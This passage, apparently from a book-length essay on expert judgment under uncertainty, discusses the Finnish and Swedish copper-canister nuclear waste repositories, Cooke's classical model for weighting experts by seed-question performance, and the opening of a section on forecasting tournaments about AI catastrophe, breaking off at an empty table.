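The case in the last row still complies because, for unlikely events, the rules compare the limit with the *expected* dose, which accounts for the event's probability. This is reasonable, and 3 millisieverts is only about what an American receives from natural sources in a year. But the rule makes compliance depend on the probability as well as the physics.

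Drilling shows this more starkly. Posiva put the highest expected dose to a driller who hits a canister at about 0.003 millisievert, using a probability of one in ten million. If the expected dose is simply the probability times the dose, the driller would actually receive

0.003 / 0.0000001 = 30,000 millisieverts,

which is several times a lethal dose if it comes all at once. The reassuring figure comes entirely from the one in ten million, and that is a judgment about human behaviour a thousand years from now, like those of the WIPP teams. Posiva has a better argument for a low number than WIPP had, since it expects nobody to find the rock at Olkiluoto worth drilling. STUK accepted this for the construction licence but asked for more data on natural resources.

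STUK also commissioned independent calculations of Posiva's cases, and these produced no significant differences. This is good evidence against a calculation error like the one that lost NASA its Mars spacecraft, but not against a wrong assumption like Kelvin's, because the second team started from the same cases.

STUK criticised the choice of cases most. It found the safety case sufficient for construction, but Posiva had not shown that its scenarios systematically covered the ways the repository might develop. Posiva had considered badly made canisters much more carefully than badly made clay barriers. Most of its performance targets also lacked a measurable criterion, so it was hard to say what would count as missing a target. STUK told Posiva to correct all this before applying to operate the repository.

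### Tests, and copper that has already lasted

Full-scale tests can show that a repository can be built as designed. Posiva and SKB practised placing canisters, buffer and backfill at the Äspö underground laboratory in Sweden, and Posiva later held a trial run at Onkalo without fuel. In 2015 STUK had required Posiva to demonstrate that it could build the design before it dug the tunnels for the waste. Such tests last months or years, so they can reveal that a machine is placing the clay crookedly, but not how the clay will behave after the next ice age.

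The tunnels also offered a chance to validate Posiva's models, which predict how much water will flow through the fractures. STUK wanted Posiva to compare those predictions with measurements from the finished tunnels. It warned that other ways of modelling the fractures could predict a drier repository, or one where a few channels carry a lot of water.

As at Yucca Mountain, extrapolating from short laboratory experiments depends on knowing why the metal lasts. Johansson (2019), in *Corrosion of copper in repository-like field tests*, a memo for SKB, argues that understanding how corrosion develops takes controlled experiments and theory, because conditions in field tests are harder to separate. A chemist who knows that copper corrodes only as fast as sulphide reaches it can calculate the loss over 100,000 years from the supply of sulphide, but the calculation is reliable only if nothing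 else attacks the copper.

Natural analogues, which are materials that nature or earlier people left in similar conditions, are the only kind of evidence that covers the right length of time. At Littleham Cove in south-west England, for example, thin sheets of natural copper have survived in clay-rich rock for more than 100 million years. This proves that copper *can* last far longer than a repository needs it to.

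The survival of natural copper does not give the probability that a particular canister will survive. Geologists cannot find copper that has dissolved, so their sample is biased towards copper that lasted. The argument that the Earth's survival proves colliders safe has much the same bias. Natural copper also has no welds, and it was not heated to 90°C with spent fuel inside it. STUK allows such "complementary considerations" and thinks they can make a safety case more reliable, but says they cannot reduce its uncertainties quantitatively.

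The site's own past is a closer analogue. STUK counted the chemical history of Olkiluoto's groundwater among Posiva's most solid evidence that conditions around the repository will remain stable. Posiva also used the last ice age to work out how another might affect the site.

### Does copper corrode without oxygen?

According to standard chemistry, pure copper hardly reacts with water unless oxygen is present. The air left in the clay when workers seal a hole will corrode the copper a little. After that, the main threat should be sulphide, which groundwater and microbes supply slowly.

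Researchers at Stockholm's Royal Institute of Technology (KTH) disagreed. SKB's literature review traces the argument back to the 1980s, but it became prominent in 2007, when Peter Szakálos and colleagues reported that copper corrodes in pure water without oxygen. If copper takes oxygen from water molecules, hydrogen is left over, so researchers can test the claim by sealing copper and water in a container and measuring the hydrogen. The KTH group found far more hydrogen than standard theory allows.

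In *A review of evidence for corrosion of copper by water* (2009), reviewers for the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority (SSM) recommended an independent experiment. The Swedish National Council for Nuclear Waste (2009), a government advisory body, held a workshop on the dispute that November, and its international panel called the finding controversial.

Mats Boman, a chemist at Uppsala University, led one of the repeat experiments. Boman (2017) told the Swedish environmental court that the copper had lost less than 0.3 millionths of a millimetre a year, and that there was far less hydrogen than stainless steel gives off. Steel matters because laboratories build their apparatus from it. The KTH researchers had underlined passages in the contract for the experiment, which Boman took as a hint that somebody had rigged the experiment.

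The fullest assessment came from two outside specialists whom SSM hired, the corrosion scientist John Scully and the consultant Timothy Hicks. Scully, Hicks and colleagues (2019), in *SSM's external experts' reviews of SKB's report on supplementary information*, found that the high hydrogen pressures "have never been duplicated". However, air leaked into some of the repeat experiments, and many readings were close to the instruments' detection limit. The experiments therefore cannot prove that the reaction never happens, but they do put an upper limit on the damage it could do. Scully and Hicks put that limit at 1 mm in a million years, and thought sulphide a much greater concern.

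Before that review, the dispute had reached the Land and Environmental Court in Nacka. On January 23, 2018, the court advised the Swedish government that SKB's plan was permissible only if SKB produced more evidence about the canister. It listed five uncertainties: corrosion of the copper in oxygen-free water, pitting by sulphide, cracking under stress, hydrogen making the copper brittle, and the effect of radiation on the last three. It did not find that the copper would fail. SSM had advised approval after looking at much the same evidence.

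### Two reviews of one canister

SKB replied in 2019 with a long report on the five issues. SSM asked Scully and Hicks to review it, and also asked two of the KTH critics, Szakálos and Christofer Leygraf. The two reviews, which SSM published in one volume, reached very different conclusions.

By this time the critics relied more on corrosion by salt than on corrosion by pure water. They argued that the clay would take thousands of years to swell because the rock at Forsmark is so dry. Until then, groundwater would trickle in through cracks in the clay and evaporate on the hot canisters. The vapour would escape to the cooler tunnel above, leaving salt on the copper. They expected the hot, salty copper to lose about 0.3 mm a year. Adding cracking and brittleness, they wrote that a cautious analysis would assume that 40% of the canisters collapse within 100 years of closure and the rest within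 1,000.

The table shows how long each rate would take to get through 50 mm of copper if it stayed constant.

| Source | Process | Loss per year | Time to penetrate 50 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boman | oxygen-free pure water | under 0.0000003 mm | over 160 million years |
| Scully and Hicks | oxygen-free water | 0.000001 mm | 50 million years |
| Szakálos and Leygraf | hot canister in salty, unswollen clay | 0.3 mm | about 170 years |

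The first two rates describe a different process from the third, so they do not refute it. SKB responds to the salt argument that the vapour will condense in cooler clay a short distance from the canister, so little water will leave the hole and little salt will build up. Scully and Hicks found this reasonable but wanted a better explanation of an experiment in Switzerland in which chloride had accumulated near a heater buried in clay.

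The critics objected that SKB's main experiments used moist air and tap water, whereas a real hole would receive salt water. One of the tests added only 1.4 litres of water over 21 days to about 40 litres of clay. The critics also noted that the copper corroded severely within a week in the only test with salt water. These specific complaints are more useful than the prediction of collapse within centuries because further experiments could settle them.

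Even the friendlier reviewers were not satisfied with SKB's evidence on stress corrosion cracking. SKB relied mostly on a test in which technicians slowly stretch a copper bar in a sulphide solution, typically for a few weeks. Some bars cracked, but sulphide reached them about 10,000 times faster than SKB expects near a canister, so the test is too harsh. It is also too short, because a crack that needs decades to start will not appear before the bar tears. Scully and Hicks recommended long experiments on copper that is already cracked. They also thought nobody had properly explained the shallow pits seen in some studies.

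SKB has left copper in heated clay at Äspö for years at a time. If trapped air causes most of the corrosion, copper buried for twenty years should have lost hardly more than copper buried for five. If water keeps corroding the copper, the loss should keep growing. SSM's *Quality assurance review* (2021) reports that most of the corrosion seemed to have happened early. The reviewers could not be absolutely certain of that, but they found no evidence that SKB had misread the results.

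The Swedish government approved the Forsmark repository in January 2022, and the environmental court issued a permit in October 2024. Construction began in January 2025, according to Joule Post's *Finland Licensed the World's First Deep Geological Repository in October 2026* (2026). The failed attempts to repeat the experiment are strong evidence that copper does not corrode quickly in oxygen-free water, which was the original question. The case against slow cracking is weaker, because it rests largely on a test that would probably have missed it.

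### The Finnish review

Finland licensed Onkalo in stages. The government approved the project in principle in 2000, and Parliament ratified that decision the next year. Posiva began digging in 2004, at first to study the rock. In 2015 it received a construction licence and STUK's list of things to improve. It applied for an operating licence on December 30, 2021.

STUK, the regulator, started its review in May 2022 and was supposed to finish by the end of 2023. The ministry extended the deadline three times, finally to June 2026. STUK's *Statement on the operating licence for a nuclear waste final disposal facility* (2025) attributed part of the delay to deficiencies and inconsistencies in Posiva's documents. STUK also saw signs that schedule pressure might lead Posiva to press ahead before it had fully met the requirements. After the burst drum at WIPP, that seems a sensible concern. Posiva's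 2025 annual report said the review had gone "fairly well", apart from small delays.

The most serious reason for the third extension was technical. Posiva had switched to a different clay from the one in its original plans, and World Nuclear News' *Further delay in Finnish repository licence review* reports that STUK still had to assess how the new clay would affect long-term safety. STUK had also found uncertainties in the safety case whose effects needed more analysis. The 2015 documents could not resolve these questions because the design had since changed.

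On August 4, 2026, STUK announced that the facility met the legal safety requirements. Xinhua's *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository* (2026) reports that STUK and its outside experts had spent more than 250 person-years on the project since 2000, or about ten people working full time. The government granted the licence eleven weeks after the announcement.

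The licence runs to the end of 2070, according to Demokraatti's *Posivalle vihreää valoa* (2026), and comes with conditions. Within ten years, Posiva must give STUK a periodic safety assessment and an updated long-term safety case, which is ordinarily updated every fifteen years. Posiva must also preserve the records the state will need after the repository closes, probably in the 2120s. It may not bury any fuel until STUK has inspected the finished facility.

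When Posiva received the licence, it still had tests to complete and gave no date for starting disposal. Joule Post expects the first canisters to go underground in the first half of 2027.

### Safety, or a thorough procedure?

STUK answers that the procedure was about safety. Its project manager, Antti Tynkkynen, said in Nuclear Engineering International's *Posiva repository clears safety review* that "demonstrating safety has been the starting point for the assessment throughout". But STUK does not treat the matter as closed, and Tynkkynen also said in World Nuclear News' *Finnish regulator gives positive decision on used fuel repository* (2026) that Posiva must learn from its first experience of running the facility. Critics think the decision was made before important questions had been answered. Wolff (2026) wrote in *Erstes Endlager*, a report in the German newspaper *taz*, that quite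 a few questions remained open, and the KTH researchers' objections apply to the Finnish canister as well as the Swedish one.

Under Goldman's condition for agreement between experts, the licence is evidence of safety only if STUK was more likely to approve a safe repository than an unsafe one. This was clearly true for many kinds of fault. STUK sent documents back, had the calculations repeated and delayed the project by more than two and a half years, so a bad weld or an arithmetical error would have been unlikely to pass its review.

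STUK would have approved the repository whether or not it had a fault that nobody knows how to look for. Suppose, with invented numbers, that before the review there was a 10% chance of a serious flaw that a careful reviewer could find, and a 2% chance of one that no reviewer would recognise. A review that catches nine in ten flaws of the first kind lowers the total from 12% to about 3%. Another 250 person-years of review might bring it close to 2%, but no lower.

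Sweden's approval of the same design adds less than a second opinion normally would, because Posiva and SKB developed it together and the reviewers in both countries drew on much of the same research. Even if the KTH critics are wrong about the copper, they named ways it could fail that SKB then had to investigate, which moved some risk from the second kind to the first. SSM deserves credit for paying them to do this work.

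The ten-year condition could serve a similar purpose. Posiva plans to bury at most 60 canisters a year, so no more than 600 of the 3,300 should be underground when the new safety case is due. Posiva could still retrieve them, at considerable cost. If copper in hot, salty conditions loses 0.3 mm a year, a canister in those conditions would be 3 mm thinner by then. Posiva could test this by burying a heated canister without fuel and digging it up.

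## Scoring experts on questions with known answers

An analyst can test experts by mixing *seed questions* with questions that nobody can answer yet. Seed questions come from the experts' own field, and the analyst already knows the answers or will soon learn them. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, developed the best-known method for doing this in the late 1980s. He called it the *classical model* because it borrows from classical statistical tests. The panels on volcanoes at Yucca Mountain and future societies at WIPP did not score experts this way.

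### Two scores and a weight

Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, set out the method. For each question, an expert gives three values. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the truth lies below the first, a 50% chance that it lies below the second and a 95% chance that it lies below the third. The three values divide the possible answers into four intervals, so she has claimed that the truth will land in them with probabilities

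p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05).

After n seed questions, the analyst counts how often the truth landed in each interval. If s₁ to s₄ are the four fractions, the mismatch between claim and result is

I(s,p) = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄).

This is zero when the fractions match the claim exactly, and it grows as they move apart. For a perfectly calibrated expert and independent questions, 2nI(s,p) roughly follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard curve that statisticians use to tell a real mismatch from bad luck. The *calibration score* is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly:

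calibration = P(χ² with 3 degrees of freedom ≥ 2nI(s,p)).

An expert could score well on calibration by giving enormous ranges, so Cooke added an *information score* for narrow ones. For each question, the analyst finds the smallest range that contains every expert's values and the true answer, and widens it a little at both ends, usually by 10%. A flat spread over that range stands for knowing nothing. If q₁ to q₄ are the shares of the range that the expert's four intervals take up, her information on that question is

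p₁ ln(p₁/q₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/q₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/q₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/q₄),

and her information score is the average over all the questions. The true answer hardly matters here, so an expert can get a high score with narrow ranges that are wrong.

The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, unless her calibration falls below a cut-off α:

w = calibration × information if calibration ≥ α, and w = 0 otherwise.

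The analyst rescales the weights so that they add up to 1 and uses them to average the experts' probability distributions. Cooke proved that with a cut-off above zero, an expert who answers very many questions maximizes her expected weight only by giving her honest values. The proof does not specify how high the cut-off should be, so in practice the analyst tries different levels and keeps the one whose combined distribution has the highest product of calibration and information on the seed questions.

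Forecasting tournaments usually score each forecast separately, often with the Brier score, a penalty based on the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome. *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (Nane and Cooke, 2024) uses an example to show why Cooke avoids this. Two forecasters each make 1,000 rain forecasts, 100 at 5%, 100 at 15% and so on up to 95%. The first is perfectly calibrated. When the second gives a probability below 50%, it rains 1% of the time, and when she gives one above 50%, it rains 99% of the time. Her probabilities are badly wrong, yet her penalty is 0.18, compared with 0.34 for the first forecaster. The example also shows a weakness in Cooke's preference for calibration, since anyone planning a picnic would rather ask the second forecaster.

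### Two experts and ten seed questions

Suppose two engineers have to estimate how long a new kind of seal will last in a salt mine. They first answer ten seed questions about older seals, whose lifetimes the analyst already knows. For simplicity, every question has a range of 0 to 100 years.

For expert A, the true answers fall 1, 4, 4 and 1 times in the four intervals. That gives

I = (0.2 × ln 2) + (0.8 × ln 0.889) ≈ 0.044,

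so 2nI is about 0.89 and A's calibration score is about 0.83. For expert B, they fall 4, 1, 1 and 4 times. His 90% ranges have missed the truth eight times out of ten, and

I = (0.8 × ln 8) + (0.2 × ln 0.222) ≈ 1.36,

so 2nI is about 27 and his score is about 0.000005.

B gives much narrower ranges than A. On a typical question, A's three values are 30, 50 and 70 years and B's are 45, 50 and 55. A's intervals take up 30%, 20%, 20% and 30% of the full range, which gives her an information score of 0.55.

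| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 0.83 | 0.000005 |
| Information | 0.55 | 1.76 |
| Product | 0.46 | 0.000009 |
| Weight without a cut-off | 99.998% | 0.002% |
| Weight with a cut-off of 0.05 | 100% | 0 |

B's ranges are a quarter as wide as A's, which triples his information score, but his calibration score is about 160,000 times lower. Calibration therefore has far more effect than information, which matters mainly between experts with similar calibration.

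For the new seal, A gives 30, 50 and 70 years, and B gives 80, 85 and 90.

| How the analyst combines them | 5% value | 50% value | 95% value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 31 | 73 | 90 |
| Performance weights | 30 | 50 | 70 |

Performance weighting makes the combined estimate the same as A's. Equal weighting gives a middle value of 73 years, even though A puts the chance of a lifetime between 70 and 80 years below 2%, and B puts it below 1%.

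A ten-question test is lenient. A's 0.83 is the highest score possible with ten questions. A perfectly calibrated expert's 90% ranges would miss four or more of the ten answers in only about one test in 80, yet an expert who misses four, two at each end, can still score 0.10 and pass a cut-off of 0.05. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites the critics Bolger and Rowe, who think ten seed questions are too few to tell whether someone is calibrated. They calculate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments. Nane and Cooke agree that the chi-square approximation is poor for so few questions and can detect only large differences between experts, but add that the differences are usually large.

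The weights also depend a good deal on luck. With many seed questions, a perfectly calibrated expert's score is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. Half the time, one of two such experts would score more than twice as high as the other, and would get more than twice the weight if their ranges were equally wide. The formula also assumes that the seed questions are independent, which they often are not. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction.

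### Forty-five panels

By 2008 Cooke and his colleagues had collected data from 45 panels, in which 521 experts gave more than 67,000 probability distributions. The subjects included leaking flanges, volcanoes, share options and bacteria in chickens. The clients were mostly companies and governments that needed the answers.

Few experts were well calibrated. Cooke and Goossens list the score of only the best expert in each panel, the one with the highest product of calibration and information. In 12 of the 45 panels, even that expert had a calibration score of 0.05 or less. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) covers all 530 experts in 49 newer panels, and about three-quarters of them scored below 0.05. If they had all been perfectly calibrated, only about one in 20 would have scored that low.

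Seniority does not guarantee a high score either. In *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients*, nine participants estimated how likely frail patients were to die within 30 days. Only two, both surgical residents still in training, scored above 0.05, and together they received 93% of the weight.

On the seed questions, performance weights gave a better combined score than equal weights in 44 of the 45 panels. In 15 panels, performance weighting gave all the weight to one expert. The gap between the two methods was sometimes large. In one panel, which estimated how fast radioactive particles settle out of the air, the equal-weight combination got a calibration score of 0.001, and the performance-weighted one got 0.52. Thirteen of the 14 true values lay above the equal-weight combination's median.

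But the analysts had used the same answers to set the weights and to judge them. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) notes that this favours Cooke's method and does not show how well the method would do on other questions.

### Questions the weights had not seen

Researchers have tested performance weights by setting them with some of the seed questions and checking them on the rest, a technique called cross-validation. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, removed one question at a time and predicted it with weights from the others. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 9 of 14 panels. Chance alone would produce a result at least that good about one time in five.

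Cooke objected that removing one question at a time is unfair to his method, and Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, explain why with a coin. One expert says that it lands heads 80% of the time, and the other says 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight, and the combined forecast is 50%. Now remove one of the tails. The remaining tosses contain one more head than tails, so the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the forecast for heads rises to

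(0.8 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.68.

The model therefore gives the missing toss, a tail, only a 32% chance. Removing a head instead makes the model underestimate the chance of a head. Removing a question likewise shifts weight towards whichever expert judged that question worst.

Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, instead split the seed questions of 13 panels in half and used each half to predict the other. Performance weights won 20 of the 26 comparisons. He put the probability of this happening by chance at 0.0012, but that is the probability of more than 20 wins, and the probability of 20 or more is 0.0047. The two comparisons within a panel are also not independent, since the same people answered both halves. Still, performance weights won both comparisons in nine panels and lost both in only two.

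Later studies mostly set the weights using 80% of the questions and tested them on the other 20%, repeating this for every possible split.

| Study | Test | Performance weights did better |
|---|---|---|
| Clemen | one question removed at a time | 9 of 14 panels |
| Cooke (2008) | two halves | 20 of 26 comparisons |
| Colson and Cooke | 80% and 20% | 26 of 33 panels |
| Cooke and colleagues | 80% and 20% | 42 of 49 panels |

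The last two rows overlap, because the 49 panels include the 33. Cooke helped produce every result in the table except Clemen's. Lin and Cheng, who were not part of his group, found a significant advantage in 28 panels but later found none in 40. They also removed one question at a time. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, reports that many of Lin and Cheng's numbers do not match the published ones, and that he could not identify the study they meant for six panels.

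The advantage of performance weights is probably real but smaller than the original comparison suggested. In the 33 panels, performance weights typically gave a combined score 3.4 times that of equal weights on the questions used to set the weights. On unseen questions in the 49 panels, the ratio was 1.6. *Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods* reports a World Health Organization study that found an advantage in 62% of 112 overlapping panels.

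The gain from performance weights comes entirely from narrower ranges. On unseen questions, the average calibration score in the 49 panels was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. In the 33 earlier panels, performance weights about doubled the information score, which roughly means ranges half as wide. Cooke and colleagues reply that a perfect expert would average 0.5, so the narrower ranges lose little accuracy. That is a good trade-off for someone buying office buildings, but less clearly so for someone worried about a disaster outside the range. When a panel had ten seed questions, each test used only two of them, too few to show reliably that a range is too narrow.

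Performance weights seem to help most when a panel contains some very poor judges. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's method to groups of language models. Simple averaging did well when all the models were good, but Cooke's weights had a clearer advantage when the group included unreliable ones.

### Does the skill carry over?

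All these tests used seed questions to predict other seed questions. A decision maker cares about questions without known answers, and the weights help with those only if the experts who did well on the seed questions are also better at answering the unknown ones.

Cooke and Goossens argue that a link between the seed questions and the questions of interest has to exist if the problem suits experts at all. Experts are useful where there are theories and related measurements but nobody can measure the quantity itself. Nobody asks them for the speed of light, because physicists have measured it, or for the likes and dislikes of a god, because there is no relevant science. Toxicologists can't poison people to find the lethal dose of a gas, but they have data on animals. In *Expert judgement*, Goossens and Cooke add the example of a toxic cloud, whose spread can be measured one kilometre from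 its source but is practically impossible to measure at 50 kilometres. These related measurements supply the seed questions. On this argument, if one toxicologist was confidently wrong about rats and her colleague was not, it would be odd to trust them equally about people.

Evidence also suggests that the differences between experts are more than noise. Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers within each of the 49 panels, so that each "expert" received a random panel member's answer to each question, and repeated this 1,000 times. If the differences were due to luck or tiredness, the real panel's average calibration score would have beaten 95% of the shuffled versions in only two or three panels, but it did so in 20. They estimate that chance alone could explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

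This shows that some people were better than others throughout a session, but they could have been better only at the kind of question on the list. The most useful evidence on whether their advantage extends to other kinds of question comes from studies where the unknown answers later became known.

In one such study, five managers and analysts at a Dutch property investor estimated 16 published office-rent indices, which served as seeds, and 15 rents for the firm's own buildings. When the actual rents became known a year later, the performance-weighted estimate of those 15 had a calibration score of 0.35, against 0.18 for equal weights, and four times the information. Skill on the seeds carried over to the firm's rents, but both sets of questions were about office rents.

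Scoring worked less well for space debris. Experts estimated how much debris there would be over the following ten years, and the seed questions were about the number of fragments tracked each year from 1961 to 1986. The experts didn't know the yearly figures and gave answers that assumed steady growth, but the real numbers fluctuated. Cooke and Goossens count the choice of seed questions as a failure because the experts had no relevant knowledge to apply. The analysts recognised this only after they saw the answers.

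A panel on how radioactive material moves through soil is more worrying, because its subject is close to what repository modellers need to know. It had four experts and 31 seed questions, and every expert and every combination of experts got a calibration score of about 0.0001. Cooke and Goossens could not find a reason for the low scores, and blamed the small number of experts and bad luck. Without the seed questions, the panel would have looked like any other, but no way of weighting the experts could have fixed its poor calibration.

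Seed questions can expose an error that all the experts share, but weighting the experts cannot correct it. Nane and Cooke show this with 20 specialists who answered 16 seed questions in 2018 for a study of melting ice sheets. On one question, the true value was at or above the 95th percentile given by 18 of them. Differences between questions explained 55% of the variation in where the truth fell within the experts' distributions, while differences between experts explained only 2%. The 2% figure understates how much the experts differed, because someone who is often far too high and equally often far too low looks average. Still, the comparison shows that on a hard question the specialists tended to be wrong in the same direction. The same could happen on a question about the year 2300, and the error would not be discovered in time.

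Cooke and Goossens cite evidence that people who do well on almanac questions, about things like populations and dates, do not reliably do well on questions from their own field. They conclude that seed questions must come from the field, which is sensible and fits Kahneman and Klein's finding that professionals can be good at one task and poor at a similar one. But the evidence also means that it matters a great deal how close a seed question is to the question of interest, and nobody can measure that for an unprecedented hazard.

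A metallurgist might be asked to estimate how fast a nickel alloy in a repository will corrode over 10,000 years. Good seed questions for her would be about the results of unpublished five-year tests. If she answers them well, she knows a lot about how the alloy behaves over five years and about the limits of that knowledge. But most of the danger to the repository comes from something five-year tests would not show, such as a crack that takes a century to start, and a colleague who scored lower might have thought harder about such cracks.

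Seed questions also test the wrong part of the distribution for a rare disaster. They show how often the truth falls outside an expert's 90% range, but a safety argument may depend on a one-in-a-million chance. It would take about 3,000 seed questions without a miss to show from scores alone, with 95% confidence, that even the values an expert expects the truth to exceed only one time in 1,000 are not too low, and no panel in the Delft database had more than 55.

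Poor scores are therefore more informative than good ones. If an expert's ranges often miss the true values of measured quantities, there is good reason to discount her ranges for unmeasured ones, and this applies to three-quarters of the 530 experts. An expert who scores well has shown that she can judge how much she doesn't know about familiar questions. She deserves more confidence than an untested expert, but how much more depends on an argument about the subject, for instance that the same chemistry governs both the five-year tests and the next ten thousand years.

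Analysts can choose seed questions that are closer to the real ones. In one Dutch flood study, the seed questions concerned water levels about two metres above a baseline, and the real questions concerned levels more than 3.5 metres above it. In *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance*, some seed answers could become known during the study, so the experts had to forecast them rather than recall or reconstruct old data. Analysts can also give the seed questions to less experienced people. Teachers at a technical training institution did significantly better than their students on technical questions, which suggests that the questions measured expertise. If specialists in a new hazard could not beat informed outsiders on any seed question, analysts would have little reason to prefer the specialists' forecasts.

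When no suitable seed questions exist, Cooke and Goossens advise the analyst to give up on *rational consensus* and do something more modest, such as surveying the range of opinion in the field. By rational consensus they mean that everyone involved commits to a scoring method before seeing its result, and that anyone who rejects the result must name a flaw in the method.

### When elicitation helps, and when it is misused

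Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, had collected experts' judgments on air pollution and climate change for decades when he assessed the practice in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making for public policy* (2014). He thought it valuable when a decision cannot wait and the best available research leaves too much uncertainty. It also requires people whose knowledge supports predictions, and he warned that some topics have no such people.

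Morgan defended the use of numbers. When he asked members of a committee advising the EPA what probability they meant by "likely" in a statement about cancer risk, the lowest values they gave spanned four orders of magnitude. Some members' probabilities for "likely" overlapped with other members' probabilities for "not likely". A panel that leaves out numbers to avoid false precision may only hide its disagreements.

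The abuse he had in mind was treating elicitation as a cheap and easy alternative to research. The Yucca Mountain reviewers had made the same complaint about the corrosion temperatures. Seed questions would not have solved that problem, since even a well-calibrated expert's estimate is a poor substitute for a measurement. Cooke's method is not especially quick either. Most of the Delft studies took one to three person-months, and Cooke and Goossens thought that leaving out the seed questions would save only some of that time. Clear guidance is also scarce. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* found too little empirical evidence behind the recommendations for almost every choice of method.

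### Whether to combine experts who disagree

Morgan and Cooke differ most over what to do with the experts' answers. Morgan thought that when experts disagree about the underlying science, analysts should usually run the analysis separately with each expert's view, rather than combine their judgments, and see whether the decision changes. The disagreement matters only if the decision changes, in which case the decision maker needs to know about it and an average would hide it.

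The choice can make a large difference. In the earlier example of five earthquake experts, four expected violent shaking once in 100,000 years and the fifth expected it once in 1,000. The SSHAC guidance allows analysts to give such an outlier a weight of 1/100 if few of the expert's colleagues share the view.

| Rule | Weight of the fifth expert | Average time between events |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1/5 | about 5,000 years |
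| Weight for a rare view | 1/100 | about 50,000 years |
| Seed scores, and the fifth expert fails | 0 | 100,000 years |
| Seed scores, and only the fifth expert passes | 1 | 1,000 years |
| Morgan's approach | none | both 1,000 and 100,000 years |

Only the two rows with seed scores use evidence about who is right. For large, rare earthquakes, that evidence would come from smaller, more common ones. The first two rows depend on whom the analyst invited or how popular a view is. Bolger and Rowe still prefer equal weights, because they doubt that anyone can measure expertise well enough to justify unequal ones. *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), a reply in the same journal, objects that they ignored the public data on how experts perform.

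The argument for combining experts' distributions is practical. A repository model needs one distribution for each of its hundreds of inputs, and running it separately for every possible choice of one expert per subject soon becomes impossible. Ten experts on each of just three subjects already give 1,000 choices. A minister who receives ten separate answers may also average them in her head or pick the one she likes, and nobody can check either.

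Analysts who do combine experts' estimates often do it badly. The simplest method is to average the experts' 5% values, their 50% values and their 95% values separately. Suppose one expert's 90% range runs from 0 to 1 and another's runs from 10 to 11. The averaged range runs from 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either expert's range and contains no value that either thought likely. Averaging the whole probability distributions instead leaves roughly half the probability near each expert's range, so a reader can still see the disagreement. Averaging values rather than distributions gave a calibration score below 0.05 in 18 of the 33 panels that Colson and Cooke studied.

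The difference matters even to someone who only wants a best guess. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their medians was 533, while the median of their averaged distributions was close to the true answer, 200. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, finds that errors in experts' single-number forecasts vary so widely that adding more forecasts may not stabilize the average.

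An analyst can publish both the separate distributions and the combination, so the dispute is about which the decision maker should act on. Cooke's rules require that reviewers can see every expert's answers, although published reports usually do not link them to names. Combining the distributions loses little information when the experts differ only in how they read the same data. It is harder to justify when they disagree about what could happen, as the two sides did over Onkalo's copper. The combined range then includes both canisters that last for millions of years and canisters that fail within centuries, and the middle of that range may describe neither outcome.

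## Asking experts and forecasters about AI catastrophe

Nobody has a list of past AI catastrophes to draw seed questions from, but two groups can still claim to know something about the danger. AI specialists understand the technology, though hardly anyone has measured how well they predict. *Superforecasters* have a measured record on other subjects. They earned the name in Philip Tetlock's earlier tournaments by predicting foreign elections, the price of gold and similar outcomes unusually well, typically a year or two ahead.

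In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock works with the economist Ezra Karger, brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, biological risks, nuclear weapons or climate change for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the tournament as a cross between a forecasting contest and a debate.

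### Four months of argument

Karger explained the design in an interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). Participants first wrote down their forecasts alone. They then argued about the forecasts in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and after that in mixed teams. In the last stage, each team read the other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their numbers at every stage and had to explain them. They wrote more than five million words in total.

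The institute set money aside to reward accurate short-range forecasts in 2024 and 2030. A bonus for being right about 2100 would motivate nobody, so it used *reciprocal scoring* for the long-range questions, as *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock 2022) had recommended a few months earlier. Participants also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would answer, and the closest predictions scored best. The best way to predict what careful people will conclude may be to think the question through.

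The institute had some evidence that reciprocal scoring works. In an experiment using questions whose answers were soon known, 500 people trying to match superforecasters did about as well as 500 who were paid for accuracy, and both groups did better than 500 people with no incentive. But reciprocal scoring can't penalise a mistake that the whole target group makes, which is a serious limitation when nobody has experienced the hazard. The institute's headline figures are in any case the participants' own estimates, which earned no accuracy bonus.

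The medians below come from the write-up of the AI results by Hadshar and the institute. Catastrophe means AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 people survive.

| AI will cause | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
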